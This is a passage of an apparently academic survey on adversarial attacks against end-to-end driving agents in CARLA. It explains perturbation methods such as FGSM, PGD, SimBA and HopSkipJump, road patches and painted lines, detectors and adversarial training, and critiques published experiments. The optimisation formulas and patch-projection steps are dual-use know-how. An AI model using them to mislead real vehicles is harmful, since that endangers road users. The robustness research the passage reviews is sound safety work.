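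The score ignores how serious a collision was, so touching a parked car at walking pace lowers it as much as hitting the car at 15 metres per second. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* criticises existing metrics for this kind of gap and proposes one that also assesses lane keeping, weaving and speed. A simpler remedy is to record the vehicle's speed at impact. CARLA's collision detector can identify the moment of impact, but CARLA's *Sensors reference* notes that it may register several collisions in a single step. An experimenter who uses the detector to count collisions therefore has to merge events from the same crash.

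### Lane deviation and time to collision

Lane deviation is the sideways distance between the vehicle and the centre of its lane, measured at every step. It reveals steering attacks that pull the vehicle sideways without causing a collision. These attacks do not lower the driving score as long as the vehicle stays on its route and on the road. Reports should give the maximum deviation as well as the average, because a short swerve barely changes the average. One second at 1.5 metres from the centre adds only 0.015 metres to the average of a 100-second run.

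Lane deviation does not reveal a failure to brake. In one attacked run in *AD²*, Transfuser stayed well centred in its lane but did not slow down when it should have. It had three collisions and scored 18, but its average deviation was 0.13 metres, less than the 0.23 metres of the golden run.

Time to collision covers this case. For a vehicle following another in the same lane, it is

TTC = g/(v − v_l),

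where g is the gap between the front bumper and the vehicle ahead, v the following vehicle's speed and v_l the speed of the vehicle ahead. With a gap of 15 metres and speeds of 10 and 4 metres per second, TTC is 2.5 seconds. The formula assumes that neither vehicle changes speed or direction, and it applies only while the following vehicle is faster. CARLA supplies the exact positions and speeds, so the experimenter can calculate TTC at every step and record the lowest value.

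Suppose the lowest time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds in the golden run, which has no attack, and 0.8 seconds when a patch delays the braking. If the vehicle stops just in time, both runs can score 100, and only the TTC shows how close the attack came to causing a crash. An attack that makes the vehicle brake for no reason widens the gap ahead and raises the TTC, so the experimenter needs the vehicle's own speed and the TTC of the vehicle behind it. SUMO is better suited to measuring the effects on a whole stream of traffic.

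### Logging the steps between image and steering

None of these measures shows why an attack failed. To find out, the experimenter logs each step inside the agent: the image as it enters the network, the waypoints, the aim angle before and after any rules, the steering command and the vehicle's position. If the waypoints do not change, the manipulation did not affect the network, perhaps because the patch was too small in the image. If the aim angle changes but the steering does not, a rule or the controller blocked the attack, as TCP's GPS rules did in the experiment by Wong and colleagues. If the steering changes but the vehicle stays in its lane, the change was probably too small or too brief to move it out.

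Comparing the logs of the golden and attacked runs frame by frame works only until the agent's commands first differ. After that, the vehicle is in a different place and the traffic reacts to it differently, so frame 500 may show an empty street in one run and a parked van in the other. *AD²* notes this effect, along with some randomness in the simulator, and compares whole runs by their infractions and route completion.

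The experimenter can make a more exact comparison within the attacked run by giving the network both the clean and the manipulated image at each step and recording both outputs, but applying only the command from the manipulated image. Any difference between the outputs is then due to the manipulation alone. If the agent stores information from earlier frames, a second copy of the agent should process the clean images, because otherwise each image would affect the output for the next.

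Complete logs take up a lot of space. An uncompressed colour image of 300 by 200 pixels takes up 180,000 bytes, so one camera recording 20 frames per second produces about 13 gigabytes per hour of driving. The Leaderboard can also save CARLA's own log of the run, but only if the experimenter sets a folder for it beforehand. A CARLA script can replay this log with different sensors and save their readings, so the experimenter can add a camera angle afterwards. The replay renders the street again and does not include images that the client altered, so the experimenter has to save those during the run.

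## Altering camera images before the model receives them

Some methods for altering an intercepted camera image use the driving network's outputs to find a small change that does as much harm as possible. Others imitate the effects of a physical attack on the camera, such as blurring, without using any information about the network. Researchers have tried both kinds in CARLA, with results ranging from no effect to the failure of every run.

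### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, borrows a calculation from training. A loss J measures how far the model's output M(x) for an image x is from the correct answer y. During training, an algorithm works out how J depends on each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker with white-box access works out how J depends on each colour value in the image, and adjusts the image to raise it:

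x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(M(x), y)).

The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one number for each colour value, giving the change in J per unit increase in that value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so every colour value moves up or down by exactly ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a change of ε = 8 is hard to see.

Such a small change can still have a large effect because an image contains so many values. A color image of 300 by 200 pixels has 180,000. Suppose changing any one of them by one unit changes J by only 0.00001. FGSM changes every value by 8 units in the direction that increases J, so J rises by 180,000 × 8 × 0.00001 = 14.4. With random noise of the same strength, about half the changes lower J instead, so the effects mostly cancel and J typically changes by about 0.03.

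This calculation assumes that J keeps changing at the same rate over the whole step, which is only roughly true of a neural network. The iterated form, known as the Basic Iterative Method, therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(M(xₜ), y))],

where x₀ is the original image and α is the step size. Proj moves any colour value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a value of 100 can climb to 108 in four steps. A fifth step in the same direction changes nothing, but if the gradient has changed sign, the value comes down again. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same method and often starts from a slightly randomised image.

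### Searching without the gradient

A black-box attacker has to find the harmful direction by submitting images. The Simple Black-box Attack, or SimBA, picks a pattern q from a fixed set, for example a single colour value or a faint wave across the image. It adds a small amount η of the pattern to the current alteration δ, and if that does not lower the model's probability for the correct class, it tries subtracting it. It keeps whichever change helps and moves on to the next pattern. The patterns do not overlap, so after T steps the alteration satisfies

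‖δ‖² ≤ Tη²,

and the attacker can limit its size by limiting the number of steps.

Each step requires one or two queries, so a search of 1,000 steps may require 2,000 queries, which takes 20 seconds if the network takes 10 milliseconds per image. The attacker must search again for the next camera frame, but can save time by starting from the previous frame's alteration.

HopSkipJump, another black-box method, uses only the model's final decision, not its probabilities. It starts with an image altered so heavily that the model gets it wrong, then makes the image as similar to the original as it can while the model's answer stays wrong.

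### Attacking a path instead of a class

These methods come from image classification, where the model chooses a class from a list and the attack succeeds when the choice changes. A driving network that outputs waypoints has no classes, so the experimenter has to define a new loss and a new test of success.

An obvious loss is the distance between the waypoints for the altered image and those for the clean one,

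J = Σ‖M(x + δ)ᵢ − M(x)ᵢ‖².

However, this loss has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its gradient there is also zero and FGSM would return the image unchanged. The experimenter can avoid this by starting the iterated form from a slightly randomised image, or by choosing a target. To stop the vehicle, for instance, the algorithm can lower the score A defined earlier, which pulls the waypoints towards the vehicle. The plus sign in front of α then becomes a minus. SimBA must similarly be changed to keep each pattern that lowers A. HopSkipJump needs a yes-or-no rule, such as "the last waypoint has moved by more than one metre", and the experimenter has to justify that threshold by its effect on the driving.

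Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked a continuous output of this kind, the openpilot network's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. They altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed this vehicle. When it was within 20 metres, the average error was 0.30 metres with random noise, 18.34 metres with FGSM and 34.45 metres with Auto-PGD, an iterated method that adjusts its own step size. A vehicle 15 metres ahead could therefore appear almost 50 metres away. These are averages of signed errors, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so random noise may have affected the estimates for individual frames more than its small average suggests.

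The methods ranked differently when Chen and colleagues used them on a stop sign detector. The detector's mAP50, a common measure of accuracy, was 95.1% under Auto-PGD, 72.7% under FGSM and 70.5% under random noise. An attack that is generally stronger can therefore be weaker against a particular output. An experimenter who tries only one method may overestimate a model's resistance, and without testing random noise, they cannot tell whether the attack's optimisation contributed anything.

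### Learning by Cheating under four attacks

Piazzesi and colleagues tested such methods in closed-loop driving in 2022. Their agent, LBC (Learning by Cheating), learned to drive by imitating another network that had access to the simulator's ground truth. They ran each of four attacks 30 times in each of the four combinations of town and route used for the golden runs, for 120 runs per attack and 480 attacked runs in total.

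| Condition | What the method does | Runs completed, of 120 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden runs | nothing | 96 | 80% |
| Spatial Transformation | shifts and rotates the image | 97 | 81% |
| HopSkipJump | searches using only the model's decisions | 62 | 52% |
| NewtonFool | follows the gradient to lower confidence in the current answer | 20 | 17% |
| Basic Iterative Method | takes repeated steps along the sign of the gradient | 0 | 0% |

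Spatial Transformation had no measurable effect, since a difference of one run in 120 is well within chance. The Basic Iterative Method prevented every run from finishing, including those on the three routes where the undisturbed agent almost always succeeded. Both gradient-based methods did more damage than the one that only queries the model, as expected from their greater access to it.

The ranking is still poor evidence of which method is most dangerous. Each attack has settings for strength and number of steps, and a larger shift or a longer search might have changed the result. The four conditions also did not include random noise of the same strength. LBC might have failed on any badly degraded image, in which case the gradient mattered less than it appears to from the table.

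Another problem is that the attack library was written for classifiers, while LBC's network predicts waypoints. To use the library, Piazzesi and colleagues had to present the network as a classifier. Such code usually treats the position of the largest number in the output as the chosen class. If the output is a list of coordinates for a straight path, with waypoints 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres ahead, the "class" is the position of the number 10, and an attack on it is designed to make some other number the largest.

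The library's measure of success has little to do with driving. If the last two waypoints both shrink to about 7 metres and end up in the wrong order, the class changes and the attack counts as a success, although the vehicle only slows down. The library records a failure when the whole path swings towards the kerb but its last point remains the furthest ahead, because the class stays the same. An attack with a loss written for waypoints could therefore do more harm than HopSkipJump did here, and with a smaller alteration. The zero result for the Basic Iterative Method is more robust, because no run finished even though the loss did not suit the task.

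Piazzesi and colleagues also injected faults into the network. A neuron fault replaces the output of one unit, while a weight fault changes a stored parameter and so affects how the network processes every later image. They conclude that these faults, too, can cause wrong decisions and endanger safety. However, they did far fewer runs here, only five for each case, and they report no golden (fault-free) runs on the same routes. An agent that completes 80% of its runs without faults will complete all five only about a third of the time. One or two failures in five are therefore weak evidence that a fault had any effect, but five failures would be hard to explain without the fault.

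### Town, motorway and the time an attack needs

In *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*, Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025) used FGSM and SimBA to alter camera images in urban and motorway scenarios. Without an attack, the collision rate was 12% in town and 3% on the motorway. Under attack, it rose to over 60% in town and over 95% on the motorway, and the time to collision fell. Higher speeds may explain the larger increase on the motorway, because a faster vehicle travels farther before its next correct decision.

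Huang and colleagues also measured how long the attacks took. A driving system has to turn an image into a command in less than 50 milliseconds, and even the fastest attack would need to be at least 60 times faster to keep up. This implies about 3 seconds of computing per image. At 20 frames per second, the alteration would arrive 60 frames late, and a vehicle travelling at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second would have covered 90 metres. The collision rates therefore apply to attacks in which the simulation pauses while the attacker computes each alteration. FGSM calculates only one gradient per image, so part of the delay may come from the software or hardware used.

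An attacker can avoid the delay by calculating in advance a single noise pattern, called a universal perturbation, that works on many different images. Adding it to every frame takes almost no time. It usually does less harm than a pattern made for each frame, since it isn't tailored to what is in view.

### Imitating physical attacks on the camera

An attacker can interfere with a camera from outside without access to the vehicle's computer, and an experimenter can approximate the result with ordinary image processing. In *Towards a Simulation-based Framework for the Security Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dos Santos and Schoop extended an open-source driving simulator with camera attacks modelled as computer graphics effects. They also described the sensors and attacks in CSP, a formal notation for interacting processes, so that a program could generate every combination for testing.

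The number of combinations grows quickly. Three cameras, each either clean or under one of four effects, give 5³ − 1 = 124 attacked states before the experimenter varies strength or timing. Dos Santos and Schoop called their results preliminary. *Simulation based attack injection at system level*, a method description from the European research project VALU3S, cites their work. It calls first experiments on machine learning systems promising but says the technique needs further exploration.

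*AD²* applied three manipulations to complete driving agents in 2026. The first imitates sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second imitates electromagnetic interference in the camera's circuits by adding coloured strips across the image at low, medium or high severity. The third is digital and adds faint traces of objects that are not there, changing each colour value by at most ε = 4 or ε = 8. The attacker could not inspect or query the agents, so the manipulations were not optimised against them.

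Transfuser and InterFuser drove the same 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. The program altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh, which at 20 frames per second means 20, five or about two altered images a second. Each agent drove 18 attacked runs, one for each combination of settings, and one golden run. Neither agent had a collision in its golden run, but Transfuser hit something in 14 of its 18 attacked runs and InterFuser in ten. LiDAR and the other sensors supplied correct data throughout, so correct distances from the LiDAR were evidently not enough to make up for the altered images.

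Route completion R and the infraction penalty P explain what went wrong in individual runs:

| Agent | Manipulation | Frames altered | R (%) | P | Score | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | Blur | every 11th | 100 | 0.36 | 36 | 2 collisions |
| Transfuser | Ghost objects, ε = 8 | all | 100 | 0.054 | 5.4 | 5 collisions, 1 red light |
| Transfuser | Ghost objects, ε = 4 | every 4th | 38.0 | 0.030 | 1.1 | 7 collisions, then blocked |
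| Transfuser | Interference, medium | all | 69.9 | 1 | 69.9 | ran out of time |
| InterFuser | Blur | every 11th | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 1 red light |
| InterFuser | Blur | every 4th | 74.7 | 0.35 | 26.1 | 1 collision, 1 red light, ran out of time |
| InterFuser | Blur | all | 9.2 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 2 collisions, 1 red light, then blocked |

Transfuser under medium interference and InterFuser under occasional blur both scored about 70. Transfuser broke no rules but was too slow, while InterFuser finished the route but ran a red light. When blur affected every fourth frame, InterFuser completed 74.7% of the route, compared with 74.2% without an attack, so its lower score comes entirely from infractions. Its penalty of 0.35 is the product of 0.7 for running a red light and 0.5 for its only collision, which was with a pedestrian, the most serious type.

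### Irregular results

Both agents scored lower the more frames the program blurred, but their scores did not consistently fall as it added interference to more frames.

| Agent | Severity | All frames | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60 |
| Transfuser | medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Transfuser | high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| InterFuser | low | 70 | 100 | 60 |
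| InterFuser | medium | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| InterFuser | high | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Transfuser drove perfectly when high-severity interference affected every fourth frame, but had three collisions when it affected only every eleventh. InterFuser scored 100 in three attacked runs, against 74.24 in its golden run. A slight change in timing may have brought it to a junction at a luckier moment or spared it some unnecessary stops, since the coloured strips themselves are unlikely to have improved its driving.

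*AD²* suggests that the effect depends on whether the strips happen to cover something important, such as a traffic light. Ordinary variation between runs is also a plausible explanation, and one run per setting is too few to distinguish between them. A single collision with a vehicle is enough to lower a perfect score to 60, and repeated golden runs would have shown how often this happens without an attack. The claim that two altered frames a second can destabilise an agent also rests on too few runs. All six of Transfuser's runs at that rate scored below its golden run, which supports the claim, but there was only one golden run to compare them with.

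*AD²* attributes InterFuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, a set of rules that limits the network's commands. This may well be right, since Wong and colleagues found that rules outside the network can block an attack. But the two agents' networks also work differently, and running InterFuser with the safety controller switched off would have tested the explanation directly.

### A detector with a perfect test result

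*AD²* is also the name of a detector that checks the camera images for manipulation without access to the driving agent's internals. It receives images from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One component then compares the three cameras' overlapping views, and another compares the two moments. The detector labels the newest images as normal, blurred, affected by interference or containing ghost objects.

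The detector's developers trained it on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled every test sample correctly, while the best competing method reached 98.1% with about 20 times as many parameters. Part of the task was easy, because a simple measure of image sharpness also found all the blurred images. That measure found none of the ghost objects, so the detector's advantage lies in the subtler manipulations.

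The perfect result covers only the three manipulations used in training. A detector can learn the typical marks of each, such as the colour of the strips, and miss a fourth kind that leaves different marks. The test also included only 1,780 normal samples, too few to guarantee a low false-alarm rate. A detector that raised a false alarm once in 2,000 frames would still have about a 41% chance of passing such a test without an error, assuming the samples are independent. At 20 frames per second, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour, and a vehicle that made an emergency stop each time would be hazardous.

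No attacker tried to avoid the detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows that it is there, can include it in the optimisation and look for the alteration δ that maximises

J(M(x + δ)) − λ · D(x + δ),

where D is the detector's estimate that the image has been manipulated and λ sets how much the attacker cares about remaining unnoticed. *AD²* argues that such an attack would need sound or radio waves of a precision that is hard to achieve near a moving vehicle. This is a reasonable defence of the result for blur and interference. It does not cover the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally and can adjust pixel by pixel. The detector also had no connection to the driving in these experiments, since its developers left the switch to a safe backup controller for future work. How many collisions it would have prevented is therefore unknown.

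### Training on altered images

Adversarial training tries to make the driving network itself less sensitive. In each round, the training program generates harmful alterations against the current network and then adjusts the weights θ so that the network copes with them:

min over θ of the average of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(M_θ(x + δ), y)].

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, extended this to UniAD and VAD, whose networks contain separate modules for tasks such as tracking, mapping and planning. They added noise to the images and to the data passed between modules, all of it chosen to raise the network's combined loss. They also adjusted how much each module's loss counted during training so that no single module dominated. They trained UniAD for three passes through the data, each of which took a full day.

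In tests on recorded data, the training made both models plan less accurately on clean images. UniAD's average planning error on these images rose from 1.08 to 1.28 metres, while its error under AutoAttack, the strongest of the standard attacks used, fell from 2.55 to 1.78. VAD lost more accuracy on clean images and gained less under attack. Its clean error rose from 0.73 to 1.08 metres, and its error under AutoAttack fell only from 1.35 to 1.24. The trained VAD also had a lower error under PGD than on clean images, 0.89 against 1.08 metres. PGD therefore did not find the worst case for planning, possibly because it was maximising the combined loss of all the modules.

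Zhang and colleagues then ran both models in CARLA 0.9.15 and added one universal noise pattern to the camera images. The table gives the driving score and the percentage of emergency-braking situations each model handled successfully.

| Model | Untrained, clean: score | Untrained, attacked: score | Trained, attacked: score | Emergency braking, same order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 | 14.5, 7.3, 27.4 |
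| VAD | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 | 14.5, 0, 11.8 |

"Trained" means after adversarial training. VAD lost about 12 points to the noise and appears to have recovered most of them after training. However, the trained VAD's score is 26.87 in the study's text and 35.39 in its table. If the lower score is correct, adversarial training improved VAD's score by little more than one point, so its closed-loop benefit depends on which figure is right.

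UniAD lost only 1.5 points before any adversarial training, which left little for the defence to restore. The model may be robust to this noise, but the steering code could also explain the small loss. Zhang and colleagues connected the models to CARLA through Bench2Drive's software, whose steering rule raised UniAD's score in separate tests but hardly changed VAD's. If that rule was active here, it may have hidden damage to UniAD's waypoints.

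The trained UniAD also handled emergency braking better under attack (27.4%) than the original did on clean images (14.5%). Resistance to noise alone cannot explain this difference, because the original's images had no added noise. Further training may have changed how the model drives in general, or the difference may be chance. Zhang and colleagues do not report closed-loop scores for the trained models on clean images, which would help distinguish these explanations.

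Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in openpilot's distance estimates. Training on a mixture of attacks cut the average error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 5.84 metres for vehicles within 20 metres. For vehicles 60 to 80 metres away, however, the retrained network underestimated the distance by an average of 43 metres under random noise. Before retraining, the same noise had caused an error of 0.14 metres. A vehicle with the retrained network might brake hard for traffic that is still far off. Chen and colleagues also tried cleaning each image with a generative model before the network received it, which lowered the error at close range to 4.98 metres but took one to two seconds per image. A closed-loop test of such a defence has to include this delay.

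## Placing adversarial patches and objects in the simulated street

A pattern on a road or wall grows and changes shape in the camera image as the vehicle approaches, and the light alters its colours. The pattern has to mislead the network over many frames, because the network makes a new prediction for each one.

### Black lines on the road

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted one or two black lines on the road, which few human drivers would find confusing. CARLA 0.8.2 could only place objects from its own library, so they changed its source code to lay blank canvases of 200 by 200 pixels at turns and junctions in the simulator's two towns. Each canvas fetched its image from a web server during the run, so a program could try a new pattern without rebuilding the town.

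Boloor and colleagues tested the imitation-learning and reinforcement-learning networks supplied with CARLA, both of which output steering, throttle and brake values directly. They could not compute gradients through the simulator, so they had to run a simulated drive past each adversarial pattern to score it, which took 20 to 40 seconds.

A single line has two parameters, its position and its angle. A pair of parallel lines also has a gap, and two independent lines have four parameters. Trying every combination in steps of 20 pixels takes about 375 runs for a single line, 1,440 for parallel lines and 12,960 for independent ones. Boloor and colleagues estimated that the runs for independent lines would take 45 days, but at the run length they report, they would take three to six days.

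They therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the patterns already tried. For an untried pattern δ, the model predicts the score f(δ) and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm then tries the pattern with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, y_max:

u(δ) = E[max(0, f(δ) − y_max)].

If y_max is 10, a pattern certain to score 10 has an expected improvement of zero. A pattern with an even chance of scoring 4 or 12 has an expected improvement of 1, so the algorithm tries it first, even though its average score is lower, at 8.

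Boloor and colleagues compared three scores: the sum of the steering angles, the deviation from the golden run's path, and the absolute difference from the golden run's steering angles, added up over all frames. The table gives the percentage of 600 optimised runs in which the vehicle entered the opposite lane or collided with something.

| Score | Left turn: opposite lane | Straight road: opposite lane | Straight road: collision | Right turn: collision |
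|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8 | 1 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Path deviation | 35.4 | 76.2 | 2.5 | 24.0 |
| Absolute steering difference | 99.8 | 77.3 | 7.5 | 95.2 |

The sum of steering angles performed poorly on the straight road because it misses a swerve that the vehicle later corrects. Steering angles of −0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 add up to zero, but their absolute differences from straight driving add up to 1.2. The algorithm kept choosing patterns similar to those that had already worked, so the percentages do not measure how often an arbitrary pair of lines would cause a crash.

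In one right turn, the painted lines made the imitation network steer 0.18 to the left instead of 0.58 to the right. Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest responses back to the image and found that they came from the lines. The kerb produced similar responses in an ordinary left turn, so the network may have mistaken the lines for a kerb.

They also tried to send the vehicle down a different road at a junction without any infraction. This worked in up to 25.9% of attempts, depending on the direction, but never when the vehicle was meant to turn left instead of going straight. Neither network had GPS rules that could correct its steering, so these results may not apply to later agents that have such rules.

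### Projecting a pattern into recorded frames

A patch has far more parameters than a few lines. A pattern of 16 by 16 colour pixels has 768 values, too many to search by driving past each candidate. Wong and colleagues therefore optimised their patches on recorded images and returned to the simulator for the final test:

1. Drive the agent past the location several times and save the camera frames along with the vehicle's state. They made five passes on a straight road and eight in a bend, where the views vary more.
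2. Calculate where the patch's corners would appear in each frame, and warp the candidate pattern to fit.
3. Give the altered frames to the network, calculate the attack's score and use the gradient to adjust the pattern. Repeat this for several hundred rounds.
4. Load the finished pattern into CARLA as a texture on a surface at the same location.
5. Let the agent drive the route again.

The second step uses the geometry of a simple camera. For a point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, the position in the image is

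u = u₀ + f·X/Z and v = v₀ + f·Y/Z,

where (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. A camera with a 100-degree field of view and an image 300 pixels wide has a focal length of 150/tan 50°, or about 126 pixels.

Suppose this camera is 1.6 metres above the road and a patch 2 metres square lies flat on the road, starting 10 metres ahead. The patch's near edge is about 25 pixels wide in the image, but the whole patch is only about 3 pixels high. At 5 metres, the near edge is 50 pixels wide and the patch is 11 or 12 pixels high. The camera therefore can't capture fine detail until the vehicle is very close to the patch. Wong and colleagues used coarse patterns, apparently 12 to 18 pixels on each side.

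They warped the pattern with differentiable functions, so the algorithm can compute how each pixel affects the network's output. In each round they also varied the brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 10% and blurred the pattern slightly. Optimising over such random changes, called expectation over transformation, makes the pattern's effect less dependent on one exact appearance.

The recordings show the street only from the vehicle's normal path, so once a patch pushes the vehicle sideways, the camera records views that the optimisation did not include. For the steering attacks, Wong and colleagues began with the early frames, where the deviation has to start, and added later frames as the pattern improved.

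### The terms of the objective

The algorithm looks for the pattern p that minimises

Σₓ [α·A(M(x + p)) + β·NPS(p) + γ·TV(p) + η·SAL(p)],

where x + p is the recorded frame x with the projected patch in it.

The attack loss A uses the earlier formulas for stopping and steering. For a network that predicts a brake value b between 0 and 1, the stopping loss is A = 1 − b, which is zero at full braking.

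The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. It is usually calculated by multiplying together each pixel's distances to all the printable colours, then summing these products across pixels, so a pixel that matches a printable colour adds nothing to the score.

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is zero for a plain surface and high for a fine checkerboard, so minimising it favours smooth patterns that remain visible from a distance.

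The saliency term, SAL, penalises patterns that attract attention. Wong and colleagues do not define it, but such terms commonly measure how colourful the pattern is.

The weights were α = 2, β = 3, γ = 15 and η = 250. They do not show which term mattered most, because the terms are on different scales. Two of the terms do little for a test in simulation. One favours printable colours, but CARLA can display colours that no printer can produce. The other makes the patch less noticeable, but under the threat statement nobody is there to notice it. Both terms narrow the choice of patterns, so a search without them might find a stronger attack.

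### Stopping TCP, NEAT and Rails

Wong and colleagues tested the patches in CARLA's Town02, on a straight road and in a right-hand bend. All three agents drove both routes without infractions in the golden runs. The stopping patches covered 4 m² of the straight road. TCP drove the road under four conditions, each of which rules out a different explanation:

| Condition | What it checks | Did TCP stop? |
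|---|---|---|
| No patch | whether the agent stops there anyway | no |
| Patch of random noise | whether any strange object on the road stops it | no |
| Optimised patch without the lighting adjustment | whether the pattern works despite a mismatch in colour | no |
| Optimised patch with the lighting adjustment | whether the full method works | yes |

All three trials of each condition gave the same result. The random-noise control shows that TCP reacted to the optimised pattern and not simply to an unfamiliar square on the road. Patches optimised for NEAT and Rails stopped those agents too.

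The lighting adjustment makes the result less realistic than it sounds. CARLA's daylight bleaches a patch's colours. Wong and colleagues considered modelling this effect but instead switched off realistic lighting for the patches, using a material setting called "Unlit". This setting displays a texture's own colours regardless of sun and shadow, so the patch behaved more like a glowing screen than a sheet of paper.

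The experiment shows that the pattern stops the agents when its colours reach the camera almost unchanged. It does not show that a printed copy would work on the same road, and the patch's failure without the adjustment is a reason to doubt that it would. Repeating the test with normal lighting on the patch at several times of day would help settle this.

### Steering with the rules on and off

The steering attacks on TCP and NEAT used two patches of 6 m² each. On the straight road, the patches were meant to send the vehicle left into the opposite lane. In the bend, they were meant to make it drive straight on.

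These patches succeeded only against TCP, and only when its GPS rules were switched off. In another test, Wong and colleagues replaced the network's aim angle with a fixed left turn, which imitates an attack that fully controls the prediction.

| Agent | Source of the aim angle | GPS rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | network, misled by the patches | on | stays in lane |
| TCP | network, misled by the patches | off | leaves lane |
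| NEAT | network, misled by the patches | on | follows the bend |
| NEAT | network, misled by the patches | off | follows the bend |
| Both | fixed left turn | on | stays in lane |
| Both | fixed left turn | off | leaves lane |

The fixed left turn gives much stronger evidence that the rules work. A patch might fail because it is weak, but in this test even complete control over the aim angle did not move the vehicle out of its lane. However, the rules are designed to catch sharp turns, so an attacker who knew them could try a smaller angle that they tolerate and let the vehicle drift.

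Wong and colleagues suggest that NEAT's PID controller blocked the patches when the rules were off, but the same controller carried out the fixed turn, which complicates that explanation. The patches only weakened the network's right turn, so their effect may have been too small or too brief. A stronger pattern might work against NEAT with its rules off.

By one estimate, GPS rules make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of Town02. The estimate comes from analyzing the Leaderboard's routes, not from driving past patches at each location, and it doesn't show that an attack would succeed in the rest of the town.

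### Tests that end at the object detector

Many experiments in CARLA place a pattern on or near a traffic sign and measure only whether an object detector recognises the sign. In *Demo*, Lan, Choong and colleagues present CARLA-A3, a toolkit for such experiments. It has separate modules for setting the weather, generating a pattern, rendering it on an object, running the detector and calculating the results. They demonstrated it by comparing patches from four attack methods in the same scene and by testing clean and altered stop signs in different weather. They give no numerical results, and no vehicle reacts to the detector's output.

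*Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (2024) places a pattern below a CARLA stop sign instead of on it, and measures the percentage of time the detector misses the sign. This percentage is a poor guide to whether a vehicle would brake, because it doesn't depend on when the misses occur. A detector that misses every other frame and one that misses every frame in the last half of the approach both score 50%, but only the latter is likely to make a vehicle drive past the sign.

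In *A Compositional Simulation Framework for Testing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Nader, Hatab and colleagues altered the camera image itself. They used FGSM and its iterated form to attack YOLOX, a detector they had trained on speed-limit signs. They measured the damage by comparing its detections on the altered images with its detections on clean ones, which excludes mistakes the detector makes without an attack.

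On 304 CARLA images, the detector under the iterated attack still found 41% of the signs it had found before. But only 2.5% of its detections were correct, and it made about 16 detections for every one it had made before the attack. A denoising network raised these figures to 77% and 19%. It worked better on real photographs, where both figures recovered to about 70%. The larger denoiser increased the processing time from about 0.04 to 0.15 seconds per image.

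Nader and colleagues could make the simulated vehicle follow the detected speed limit, so false signs could change how it drove. But they report no speeds or collisions, so the effect on its driving is unknown.

Researchers can still use detector tests to find defences to try on a complete vehicle. Cornelius and colleagues showed that an ordinary detector could recognise a CARLA stop sign from the depth image alone, which records distances but no colours. An attacker would then have to change the sign's shape as well as its surface. CARLA's depth camera provides exact distances, so a real sensor may offer less protection.

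### Why a missed sign may not cause a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from a detector make a vehicle drive past the signs without stopping. They printed full-size signs carrying published attack patterns, filmed them at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then reproduced these detection rates in SVL, another driving simulator, by randomly deleting detections in a simulated vehicle with a tracker, a planner and a controller.

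The five attack-detector combinations had average success rates of 5% to 71% against the detectors, but none made the vehicle cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed.

The average success rate can overstate an attack's effect because it gives equal weight to every distance, including those at which the detector also misses an unaltered sign. The RP₂ attack scored 71.2% against the YOLOv2 detector. An unaltered sign would score about 66% by the same calculation, because YOLOv2 never detected it from more than 20 metres away. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

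The tracker also keeps a sign in memory when the detector misses it for a few frames. Baidu's Apollo starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. Under one of the attacks on YOLOv3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a vehicle at 30 miles per hour has to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is less than one in a million.

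Real misses may not be independent. A bad viewing angle or a reflection can affect many consecutive frames, which makes a long gap more likely. Random deletion leaves this out, so the experiment may underestimate the original attacks.

Wang and colleagues then designed a stronger attack, SysAdv, which concentrates on the distances between where the detector first finds a clean sign and the last point where the vehicle can still stop. It also changes how often each sign size appears during the optimisation.

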